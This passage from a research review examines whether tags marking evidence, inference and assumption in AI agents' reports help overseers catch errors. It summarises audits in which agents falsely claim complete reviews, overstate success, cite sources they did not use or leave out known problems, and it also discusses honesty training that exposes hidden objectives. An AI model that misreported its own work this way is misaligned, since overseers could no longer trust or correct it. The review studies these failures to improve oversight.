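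*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) found that training a model to admit factual errors also made it more likely to admit hidden objectives. However, *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* (Chaurasia, Tan and Li, 2026) notes that this training causes the model to make more factual errors. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids such side effects by putting the honest reporting in an add-on that stays switched off while the model does its main work.

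### Separating the label from the rewriting

Besides having tags, a tagged report differs from an ordinary one by repeating facts, breaking them into separate claims and arranging them in a table, any of which could affect the reader. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) separated these effects in *What Counts as Evidence?*, using language models rather than people as the readers in their experiment.

In the main test, two sources disagreed. One had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers swapped the two track records and changed nothing else. A reader who takes track records into account should tend to switch sides, so they measured how much the swap changed the share of choices for one side.

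They used 500 scenarios and five versions of the text. The first was the original. The second added irrelevant material of matching length (a sham), and the third restated the relevant facts in prose. The fourth put the same facts in an "epistemic ledger", organized by source and by how the pieces of evidence were related. The fifth added a rule for weighing the evidence to the ledger. The table gives the effect of the swap in percentage points.

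| What the model read | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| With sham material | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| With the facts restated in prose | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| With the ledger | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| With the ledger and the rule | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts made both models more responsive to the track records, but putting them in a ledger added little. The 4.2-point gain for Qwen3.6 was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Telling the models how to weigh the evidence had by far the largest effect. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, barely responded to the track records in any version, with effects of 0.6 points or less.

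The ledger did help with repeated evidence. Compared with the prose restatement, it made the two larger models distinguish more strongly between two reports from separate observations and two from the same one (by 9.4 and 10.6 points). Users of ACH failed to make this distinction with overlapping cues, so a tag that identifies the original source might be more useful than one that reads only "evidence".

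In the original version, changing the order of the reports shifted the larger models' choices by 41.8 and 26.7 points. Adding only the sham text, which was structured but irrelevant, cut these shifts to 16.0 and 11.7 points. Without this control, the researchers could have credited the ledger with an improvement that came largely from adding any structured text.

Lack of understanding doesn't explain why the models ignored the track records. Qwen3.8-27B, which took part only in the wider benchmark, identified the more reliable source 99.5% of the time, yet swapping the records had no effect on its choices. The same swap completely reversed GPT-6 Sol's choices. Similarly, the ACH users in the tribe experiment rated the cues well but drew no better conclusions.

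These results are directly relevant to systems in which one model checks another's report, but they are weak evidence about human overseers, who may find a table much easier to use than a paragraph. The disputed scenarios had no right answer, so Zhang and colleagues could measure whether readers used the track records but not whether they caught more errors. A test with people would need the same controls: a prose restatement to isolate the effect of the tags, and a separate group that is also taught how to use them.

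## Audits of what agents report about their own work

The best way to judge self-assigned tags would be to compare every tag in a few hundred reports with a log of what the agent did. Nobody seems to have published such an audit, but researchers have checked thousands of ordinary statements by agents about their own work. Those checks are relevant because an agent that claims to have read a file it never opened would presumably also tag that claim as evidence.

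An agent can misrepresent its support for a claim in three ways, which cost the overseer different things.

| Fault | Example from the clinic | Cost to the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| The pointer does not support the claim | The agent cites the staff memo for "the texts caused the rise", but the memo gives only the date of the switch | The claim passes unless somebody opens the memo, which takes a minute |
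| The source supports the claim, but the agent did not use it | The agent remembers from its training that people ignore text reminders, then finds an article that agrees | Opening the article reveals nothing wrong, and the overseer never hears about articles that disagree |
| The agent leaves an assumption unmentioned | The agent compares the raw totals and never mentions bookings | There is nothing to open, so the overseer has to think of the question unaided |

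Unmentioned assumptions are probably the most harmful. An unused source usually harms error detection the least, because the claim still has support.

### Reviews that skipped files

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five review jobs, such as checking a payments service before release and vetting 240 mathematical proofs. Each job had 100 to 519 files, which together were short enough for the main commercial models to take in. The researchers planted one to four defects in each set of files and ran each model 20 times per job, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the jobs. They asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

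A program then searched each log for lines that occurred in only one file, and counted a file as opened if the agent had seen at least one of its unique lines. For incomplete reviews, Claude Opus 4.8 read the agent's report alongside the list of unopened files and decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it out, or claimed a complete review. It judged each report eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91% of them. This consistency doesn't show that the verdicts were correct.

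Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs they claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% they didn't mention what they had left unopened. The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Some claims were blatantly false. Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 proofs in full, but it had opened only one. Other claims were misleading but literally true, such as GPT-5.6-terra's report that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program when it had opened only 136 of them. Checking evidence tags against the log would expose Sonnet's claim but not Terra's.

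Misleading reports also differed by model. When Claude Opus 5 had skipped files, its reports always included a statement about coverage, but 59% of those statements were false. Grok-4.6's reports made false claims in only 10% of its incomplete runs and omitted the gap in 66%. A stricter check on evidence tags would therefore help an overseer using Opus much more than one using Grok.

The planted defects show what the skipped files cost.

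| What the agent did | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 42% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 58% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 77% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file, mainly because they hadn't read the relevant lines. Agents reported 83% of the defects they had read in full and 2% of the others.

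Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof job, where defects were hardest to spot. This is encouraging for tags, because the admissions pointed to work that needed another look.

In a further experiment, the researchers required six of the models to share the work among helper agents. The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, and the number of those with misleading reports fell from 276 to 183. However, the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%, which made the remaining gaps harder to find.

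Agents can also misreport a file they have opened. Some models that read a faulty proof restated the bad step in its correct form and then certified the proof. An evidence tag on such a claim would point to the right file, and the overseer would notice the fault only by closely comparing the claim's wording with the file's.

These rates shouldn't be applied to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues used large, scattered collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, and they developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus.

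### False claims in everyday coding

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied real conversations between developers and agents. It called a claim unfaithful if the agent's own records contradicted it or were not enough to establish it. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

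An analysis of the kinds of false claims agents make used a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Some claims fell into two categories.

| Type | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported "All clean" on the basis of one line of output that did not rule out errors |
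| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silence without testing it separately |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a fix was running well, but the health check was for an older version |

Many of the overstated reports of success were based on a real result. One agent ran a plugin against a stand-in for the actual program, saw it start in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that it would start normally. The plugin hung on the next attempt. A rule requiring agents to label claims might have helped, but only if the agent had first separated "the test passed" (evidence) from "the plugin will start normally" (inference).

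The percentages in the table cover only errors that users noticed, so they probably understate how common subtler errors are. Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, not counting the time the user spent reading and thinking.

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which has GPT-6 Astra check each claim against the agent's log, using the categories above as a guide. They compared it with the same model whose prompt only asked it to find unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

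| | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 60% | 4% |
| FaithDetector | 87% | 2% |

These rates and the detector's precision (91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful) imply that about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful, twice the error rate in the 40-claim example. The same team wrote the categories, the labels and the detector, which may make the result look better than it is. Still, the result suggests that a second system with access to the log could assign tags more reliably than the agent that wrote the report.

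### Quotations that do not establish the answer

A model can follow a rule that every evidence claim must include an exact quotation and still have no evidence. In *Reading Is Not Leaking*, Al Ameen (2026) gave four language models the public records of 16 invented companies, told them to quote the records exactly, and asked them 128 questions about each company. Depending on the model, all the quotations were word-for-word in 70% to 99% of the cited answers.

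Judges who did not know the right answers then assessed whether the cited records established what the model had said. Among correct answers with exact quotations, the records were sufficient 65% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash, about 30% for Gemma 4 and Mistral Medium 3.5, and 3% for Llama 3.1 8B. In one insufficient citation, a model supported "no funding round is being prepared" with a sentence about the previous year's accounts. Such an answer is a guess, though it is usually right because most companies aren't raising money at any given time. A second judge agreed with the first about whether the citation was sufficient on 109 of 120 answers.

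When Al Ameen added articles that stated many of the answers in plain prose, the shares rose to between 48% and 90%. So the models cited well when the records contained the answer, but often cited something even when the records lacked it. This is a problem for tags, because the claims that most need an assumption tag would get an evidence tag and a quotation that passes an automatic check.

### Sources the model did not use

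Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish a correct citation, where the source supports the statement, from a faithful one, where the source also influenced what the model wrote. A model that already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany can answer from memory and then cite a document that agrees. The answer and citation look the same to the reader as they would if the model had relied on the document.

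Researchers tested Command R+, a model its developer had trained to answer from documents. They took a short phrase from one of its cited answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added it without context to a different document, and asked the question again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 55% if the model had previously cited it for something else, and 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited.

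Wallat and colleagues summarize this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. That figure is the rate at which one model cited planted text under the most favorable of three conditions, so it doesn't measure the share of the model's ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The experiment does show that the model often chose citations by matching words.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, came closer to measuring how often models ordinarily answer from memory instead of from the documents. They picked a number, usually a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the documents, changed it throughout the documents, and asked again. The model had used the documents if it gave the new number, and had answered from memory if it gave the original.

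Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers that could be classified came from memory. The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of those answers, about as often as when they had used the documents. The share of answers from memory depended on how much the researchers had changed the documents. For one model, it was 4.6% when they moved dates by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved them by more than a century, perhaps because a model is less likely to use a document with an absurd date.

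Three graduate students classified 120 answers from one model without seeing the automatic labels. Individually, they agreed with the labels 77% to 82% of the time, and their majority verdict agreed 83% of the time (a kappa of .66). Of the 20 answers on which the majority disagreed, 18 were labeled as using the documents, but the students thought the model had answered from memory. In most of these 18, the model had repeated the altered date while objecting that it looked wrong. The labels are therefore reasonable but not exact, and by the students' reading they undercount answers from memory.

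Software that checks whether a document supports a claim did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of answer apart. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is a good reason to expect failure on ordinary documents, but the altered documents in this test contradicted the answers from memory. The software therefore also missed a plain conflict between two dates, which a person who opened the source would probably see.

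### What agents leave out

Whether an agent mentions its assumptions depends heavily on the model. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip. GPT and Claude models, except for their smaller versions, tended to state their assumptions. Models from Qwen and Google often filled in missing information without asking or telling the user. A traveler who relies on public transport might then book a hotel before discovering that the plan assumes a car. A language model classified the agents' behavior, and it agreed with a majority of human annotators 84% of the time across all the behaviors in the study.

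In *AM-Bench* (2026), agents guessed wrong far more often about constraints than about goals or background information. When the instructions left a constraint out or made it ambiguous, 77.5% of completed runs broke the constraint the user had intended. The corresponding figures were 5.6% for gaps in the goal and 8.0% for gaps in the background information. These figures don't measure how often agents disclosed their guesses, but they suggest that overseers should ask first about limits and prohibitions.

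Agents also leave out problems they know about. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents at four points in each of 37 coding tasks and asked them questions about the work so far. The agents answered 93.6% correctly. A language model that read the full record of the work scored 92.7%, but one that read only the agents' reports scored 52.0%. In one task, an agent found that changing a password could crash a website under certain conditions and never mentioned this in its progress reports.

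Many of the questions were about minor details, but the reports still left a gap of 36 points on those that two other models both rated as relevant to a supervisor. The gap was 35 points at the end of 30 tasks where the agent's fix had passed hidden tests.

The most useful finding for tags is that a disclosure probably needs specific details to be informative. Human annotators examined a sample of the facts that readers couldn't recover from the reports, and judged that more than half were mentioned in too little detail and most of the rest weren't mentioned at all. Adding a bare mention to such a report made no detectable difference to what a model could learn from it. Adding the supporting details raised the score by 19 points compared with the bare mention, although the researchers used the reference answers to choose those details. An entry such as "Assumption: normal operating conditions"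 would therefore probably be of little use to the clinic's manager. If the entry were "Assumption: bookings in September were about the same as in August", the manager would know what to look up.

### Conclusions drawn after a failed check

An agent can report every observation correctly and still draw a conclusion that its own results rule out. In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 97 industrial data analysis tasks in which each step depends on an earlier check. For example, an engineer shouldn't calculate how well a factory process meets its specifications if a control chart shows that the process is unstable. Agents took the right next step 92% of the time when a check passed, but only 19% of the time when it failed. In 174 cases, an agent correctly computed the failing result and then ran the analysis that the result ruled out.

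Running a pointless calculation does no harm if the agent leaves it out of the report, so certified quality experts also examined a sample of reports from 11 of the agents, without knowing which agent had written each one. From 40 decisions where a check had failed, Peng and colleagues estimate that agents relied on invalid evidence in their reports 47% of the time, with an interval from 31% to 61%. The experts also found overclaiming in 30% of 20 comparable cases where the check had passed.

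Tags alone would not expose these errors. An agent would be correct to tag "the control chart shows an unstable process" as evidence and "the process meets its specifications" as an inference. The overseer would still have to notice that the first claim undermines the second, which takes some knowledge of statistics. Language models may not yet be able to do this for the overseer, since three that judged the same reports agreed only moderately with the experts.

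### How honest the tags would have to be

The 40-claim example can turn these audits into a rough forecast. Suppose the agent tags each of its two wrong assumptions as an assumption with probability *q*, and as evidence otherwise. An overseer who first checks the claims tagged as assumptions then finds 0.6 + 1.8*q* errors on average, compared with one from random checking, so the tags help only if *q* is above about 22%.

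The nearest available stand-in for *q* is how often agents in the study by Smyth and colleagues admitted that a review was incomplete.

| | Incomplete reviews admitted | Errors found in the 40-claim example |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41% | 1.3 |
| All 12 models | 20% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 4% | 0.7 |

By this estimate, tags from the average model would be slightly worse than no tags, and the choice of model would matter more than the wording of the rule. This is only a starting estimate, because a skipped file is different from a wrong assumption, and most of the agents in these audits were not told to tag their claims.

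A tag rule could raise *q* considerably. The agents studied by Xu and colleagues correctly answered nearly all the questions about their work when asked. But when Smyth and colleagues asked agents for a statement of scope, most of those that had skipped files gave a misleading one. A specific question ("Which files did you not open?") might work better than a general request.

Instructions can also make an agent overcorrect. When Peng and colleagues told agents that stopping for a good reason counted as completing the task, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy after failed checks rose from 23% to 79%, but its accuracy after passed checks fell from 82% to 67%. A strongly worded rule for tagging claims could similarly lead an agent to mark sound claims as assumptions, and the audits include no estimate of how often that would happen.

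An organization can't find out how its agent would behave just by asking it. Song and colleagues had models describe their usual behavior, and the descriptions matched what the models most often did on only about half of the 23 behaviors studied. To find out whether an agent labels its claims accurately, someone would have to check a sample of its labeled reports against its logs.

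## Experiments on readers of labelled AI text

*Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing how much readers would gain from tags that were always right, whereas many self-assigned tags might be wrong. In the study, 81 people rated three short passages each, on silk, matcha and quantum computing, from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some passages were accurate and others were fluent but made up, such as a history of silk under a nonexistent "Hua Dynasty".

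Each person saw one passage with no label, one with a "Made with AI" banner and one with a "provenance density" panel, which showed how many of the passage's claims had support ("5/5 claims verified"). The panel was an oracle tag, because the researchers set it themselves and always gave accurate passages a high score and fabricated ones an empty score.

| | Fabricated text | Accurate text | Gap |
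|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Provenance-density panel | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

Readers could tell the two kinds of passage apart by a wide margin with the panel, but not without a label (the gap of −0.50 could easily be due to chance). However, the panel nearly gave them the answer, because nobody should believe a passage with no verified claims. An epistemic-status tag reveals much less, since a false claim can be correctly tagged as evidence. Even with the panel, readers gave the fabricated passages nearly 4 points out of 10.

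Zhang and colleagues call their result an upper bound for this reason. A working panel would sometimes show "5/5" beside a false passage, which would presumably make people trust the passage more. The experiment included no such cases.

There is also a flaw in the design. Three groups of participants saw these combinations:

| | Silk | Matcha | Quantum computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | No label, fabricated | "Made with AI", accurate | Panel, accurate |
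| Group 2 | "Made with AI", accurate | Panel, fabricated | No label, accurate |
| Group 3 | Panel, accurate | No label, fabricated | "Made with AI", fabricated |

The researchers acknowledge that the panel appeared with fabricated text on only one topic, matcha. All three gaps are between passages on different topics. The only accurate passage without a label was about quantum computing, and the fabricated ones without a label were about silk and matcha. If people find quantum computing harder to believe than matcha, that alone could explain why they seemed unable to spot the fabrications. A difference in topic probably can't account for a gap of more than four points, but the exact size isn't very informative.

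### Computing the panel's score automatically

The same paper describes software that would fill in the panel without human help. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits an answer into separate claims.
2. A program searches the web for each claim and takes the top three results.
3. Each result gets a weight *w*, which is the website's reputation (1 for sites such as Wikipedia and government pages, 0.1 for sites such as Reddit, 0.5 for most others) multiplied by the cube of the share of the claim's capitalized keywords that appear in the search result.
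4. The model answers the original question five times, and another program calculates *P*, the share of pairs of answers that contradict each other.

The score is then

(1 − *P*) × tanh(*S* / 5),

where *S* adds up the support for all the claims, and the support for one claim is the sum of its weights raised to the power 1.2. The function tanh keeps the result below 1. Suppose an answer makes five claims and each has three reputable, fully matching results. Each claim then contributes 3^1.2, or about 3.7, and if the five answers agree, the score is tanh(3.7), or 0.999.

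Adding ten claims with no support would leave *S* unchanged, so the score would stay at 0.999 as long as the five answers still agreed. Despite its name, the score measures the total support in a text, not the share of claims that have it. Matching keywords also can't distinguish a page that confirms a claim from one that refutes it, the weakness that ruined KLM's word-overlap score.

Zhang and colleagues tested the software on 200 answers from GPT-4o mini. A second model classified 41 of them as hallucinated. They calculated the AUC, which here is the chance that a sound answer scores higher than a hallucinated one.

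| | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full score | 0.535 |
| Support from web searches alone | 0.470 |
| Agreement among the five answers alone | 0.601 |

The full score was barely better than chance (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.64). On the 50 questions about recent events, agreement among the answers did much better (0.918), but only three of those answers were hallucinated. A reader who trusted the full score as much as participants trusted the oracle panel would gain almost nothing from it.

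### Links from a figure to its calculation

A second experiment with near-perfect labels used labels closer to evidence tags. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, built a chatbot that analyses visits to a shopping website and links each figure to the steps that produced it. If the chatbot reports that 31.3% of users abandoned their sessions, hovering over the number shows that it covers mobile users in South Africa, of whom 67.3% put something in their cart and 36% went on to the checkout.

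Ninety people, in three groups of 30, rated ten of the chatbot's statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to 3 (very accurate). Four of the ten were wrong.

| What people saw beside the statement | Wrong statements | Correct statements |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.63 | 1.11 |
| The program code and its output | 0.03 | 2.40 |
| The linked steps, with errors marked in red | −2.17 | 2.79 |

The linked steps seem to have worked extremely well, but the red marks make it impossible to know how much the steps contributed. An agent that could mark its own wrong claims in red could also correct them. One wrong claim was that email brought in 45% of the traffic from customers aged 45 to 70. The calculation had left out the age filter, so the figure covered all ages. An ordinary evidence tag would link to that same calculation, and the reader would have to notice the missing filter.

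The code group is more informative because its members had to find the errors themselves. They rated the wrong statements 1.6 points lower than the group that saw nothing, even though about half of the code group were beginners at programming or had never done any. So seeing the underlying work can help people even without a verdict attached. But it didn't help enough, because their average rating of the wrong statements was still almost exactly neutral, and they rated the chatbot's overall reliability at 1.80 after four of its ten statements had been wrong.

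An earlier experiment with 90 other people used only correct statements. Confidence ratings rose from 0.93 with no explanation to 2.44 with code and 2.55 with linked steps. With no errors to catch, the experiment can't show whether people were more confident because they checked the explanations or just because they saw that explanations were provided.

### Evidence one click away

Three other experiments recorded whether people accepted or rejected answers, some of which were wrong. Detection and false alarm rates, or something close to them, can be calculated from these records.

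In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An AI system answered each question and was wrong half the time. Its answers came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with links to three sources, or with both.

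| What came with the answer | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 33% |
| Explanation | 17% | 22% |
| Sources | 32% | 27% |
| Explanation and sources | 23% | 20% |

Sources improved both rates. Explanations made people accept more answers, whether correct or wrong, and adding an explanation to an answer with sources removed most of the sources' benefit for detecting wrong answers. All the detection rates are low because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so the AI's wrong answers often looked more plausible than its correct ones.

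Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When people did open one beside a wrong answer, they rejected the answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they left the sources closed and 20% when there were none. People who open sources may be more careful in general, so opening a source may have a smaller effect than these figures suggest. Discouragingly, people who opened a source still did not reject 63% of wrong answers, even though the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

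The experiment also bears on whether people notice when a conclusion conflicts with the reasoning beside it, which the ACH studies left open. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million and 430 million. People rejected 30% of the answers with contradictory explanations and 17% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by accident on particular questions, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference. Even so, people did not reject about 70% of the answers with contradictory explanations, although the texts were less than 180 words long.

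Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found much higher detection rates when people had to look at the evidence. A language model had extracted 15 facts from three articles about threatened animals, and the researchers replaced about 30% of the facts shown to each person with plausible errors. For example, an article on capercaillie, a large grouse, reported that feeding predators elsewhere cut the share of nests they raided from 53% to 22%. In the false version, breeding success rose by 35%. One group of 54 people checked the facts against the full article, another against the three paragraphs worded most like the extracted fact, and a third against a language model's explanation.

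The published averages imply these rates:

| What people checked against | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Seconds per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 46 |
| Three paragraphs | 81% | 16% | 33 |
| Model's explanation | 41% | 2% | 25 |

Overall accuracy was 86%, 83% and 81%, with no statistically significant difference, even though explanations nearly halved the detection rate. Accuracy obscured this drop because most of the facts were correct, and a person who accepts nearly everything will be right about those.

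The explanations were worse than a neutral check would have been, because the researchers had told the model to justify every claim, including the false ones, though it sometimes objected instead. Participants, however, read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. This is a harsh test of explanations, but an agent that explains its own inference is also arguing for a conclusion it has already reached.

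The results with paragraphs suggest that a pointer should lead to a passage, not just to a document. Paragraphs saved time, and people who had them caught at least as many errors, though they also rejected more correct facts. Claims that summarize a whole document may be the exception. On lists and summaries, people with the full article judged more accurately than those with explanations. They also did somewhat better than those with paragraphs, but that difference may be due to chance.

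Detection was much better here than in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, partly because Irons and colleagues discarded responses when participants had barely opened the material. Their figures therefore describe readers who look at the material. The facts may also have been easier to check in their experiment.

Putting the evidence in the same window can get more people to look at it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) did this in a fact-checking task with 208 people. An AI system judged eight claims true or false and was wrong about half of them. Participants could open two documents using buttons next to each verdict. All but three people opened at least one, and 64% opened both documents for every claim.

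Participants could either use the AI's verdict or ask for more research. They asked for more research on 64% of the wrong verdicts and 27% of the correct ones. They probably spotted fewer than 64% of the wrong verdicts, because a person can ask for more research without having noticed an error. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped.

It did test explanations. One group read why the AI had reached its verdict, another read what made it more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a percentage for certainty. The groups used wrong verdicts 39%, 32% and 36% of the time, differences that chance could explain. But explanations reduced reading. In the two groups that had them, 57% and 55% of people opened every document, compared with 83% in the group without. A well-written inference in a tagged report could similarly discourage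 the overseer from opening the evidence behind it.

The certainty percentages were bad labels because they carried no information about whether a verdict was correct. The researchers had balanced the claims so that the AI was right equally often at high and low certainty. People were still more likely to use high-certainty verdicts (63%) than low-certainty ones (47%).

### How the size of the effect depends on the test

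Some experiments measured only trust, which can rise without good reason. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), people trusted a chatbot's answers more when the answers included citations, even randomly chosen ones. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

The table sorts the main experiments by how reliable the label or aid was, whether readers could access the evidence, and what the researchers measured.

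| Experiment | Reliability of the label or aid | Access to the evidence | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, panel | Always correct | Source names only | Ratings of truth |
| Law and colleagues, linked steps | Always correct, errors in red | On display | Ratings of accuracy |
| Law and colleagues, code | No label | On display | Ratings of accuracy |
| Kim and colleagues, sources | Sources mostly accurate | One click, on another site | Acceptance of right and wrong answers |
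| Irons and colleagues, paragraphs | Genuine extracts | One click, same window | Acceptance of right and wrong answers |
| Irons and colleagues, explanations | Often argued for false answers | None beyond the explanation | Acceptance of right and wrong answers |
| Warren and colleagues, certainty | Uninformative | One click, same window | Use of right and wrong verdicts |
| Ding and colleagues, citations | Sometimes random | Citations could be checked | Trust |

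The largest gains come from the first two rows, where a correct label made it nearly obvious which text was false and people only had to rate it. When readers had to work out the error from sources, as in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, detection rose by at most 10 points. An accurate evidence label is much more like those sources than like a mark that flags an error.

An assumption label doesn't fit any row of the table well. It warns readers but gives them no source to open, so the closest comparison is with hedges and warnings.

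### Hedged wording and warnings

Kim et al. (2024) tested hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." in answers to medical questions. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) list this study among the few experiments that examined both whether people verify answers and whether they rely on them. Irons et al. and Warren et al. cite such research as showing that first-person hedges make people rely less on wrong answers.

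Steyvers and colleagues (2025) matched the wording of a model's explanations to its internal confidence. Blanchard and colleagues report that this narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy. This design is better for oversight than hedging every answer, which would not help readers decide which ones to check. But it depends on the model's confidence being a good guide, which it would not have been if the clinic's agent was sure about the bookings.

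The newer trial by Warren and colleagues is less encouraging. Its explanations of uncertainty described specific conflicts in the evidence, which should be more useful than "I'm not sure", but they had no detectable effect on participants' use of wrong verdicts. Some participants found the explanations confusing. Participants could also see documents next to each verdict, so the explanations may have added little.

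General warnings about AI errors help less than descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail. In an experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, medical students who read that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" were no less likely to follow its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of a system's specific weaknesses helped people verify errors in three tasks. These results favor tagging individual claims over putting a disclaimer at the top of the report. They also support adding the agent's track record to the tag.

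### What labels do to the claims without them

Labelling some claims can change how people read the rest. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed that this could happen even if everyone reasoned perfectly. Suppose a reader thinks a headline has a chance *p* of being true, and that fact-checkers have examined it with probability *q*. If the checkers never make mistakes and put a warning on every false headline they examine, the chance that a headline without a warning is true is

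*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)).

With *p* at 50% and *q* at 75%, a headline with no warning has an 80% chance of being true. The missing warning raises the reader's belief in the headline by 30 points, whether the headline is true or is a false one that nobody checked. If the checkers also mark true headlines as true, a headline with no mark must be unchecked, and its chance of being true returns to 50%.

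In the first of two experiments, 5,271 Americans rated 24 headlines. Some participants saw the notice "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on half of the false headlines. The notice made those headlines seem less accurate and the other headlines seem more accurate, though the increase was only about a third the size of the decrease. Both effects were small, perhaps because many people overlooked the notice.

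The second experiment used a red "FALSE" stamp and asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing.

| | False headlines with a stamp | False headlines without a stamp | True headlines without a stamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stamps used | – | 29.8% | 40.9% |
| "FALSE" on three-quarters of the false headlines | 16.1% | 36.2% | 44.5% |

When the researchers also stamped three-quarters of the true headlines "TRUE", the boost for unmarked headlines reversed slightly, as the model had predicted.

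Later experiments found similar effects with labels for AI-generated images. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed people in Germany Instagram-style posts. Labels made AI images seem less authentic by 0.27 standard deviations and made unlabelled images seem more authentic by about a fifth as much. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 respondents, also found that unlabelled images seemed more authentic when others had labels. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that when AI images had labels, people more often believed misleading claims illustrated with ordinary photographs.

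ICD 203 requires analysts to flag only certain assumptions, and an agent that followed a similar rule would leave most of its report unmarked. Readers might then assume that the unmarked claims had been checked. Tagging every claim avoids this, much as the "TRUE" stamps did, but readers may instead assume that any claim tagged as evidence has been checked.

Whether that is harmful depends on how accurately the agent tags its claims. In the 40-claim report with correct tags, only 1 of the 24 evidence claims is wrong (4%, compared with 10% for the whole report), so readers are right to trust them more. If the agent tags both wrong assumptions as evidence, 3 of 26 evidence claims are wrong (12%). Readers would then be placing more trust in claims that are slightly more likely than average to be wrong.

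### Labels that name the author

The "Made with AI" banner is a different kind of label because it describes who wrote a text, not what supports it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that people thought the same text was less accurate when it had an AI label, but the label had no significant effect on their support for the policy described. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policy. The messages were about equally persuasive whether people believed the author was an AI or a human expert, or were told nothing.

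Labels can also affect how carefully people examine reasoning, which matters for inferences. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) had 505 people rate, from 1 to 5, the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. The pool of comments and the rating scale were the same for everyone, but the stated author differed between groups.

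| Stated author | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Readers rated sound comments similarly in every group, at 3.84 on average. They were about as strict with the AI label as with no label. Labels that put a human first made them more lenient, but only towards bad arguments. The groups that saw those labels also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they read less critically.

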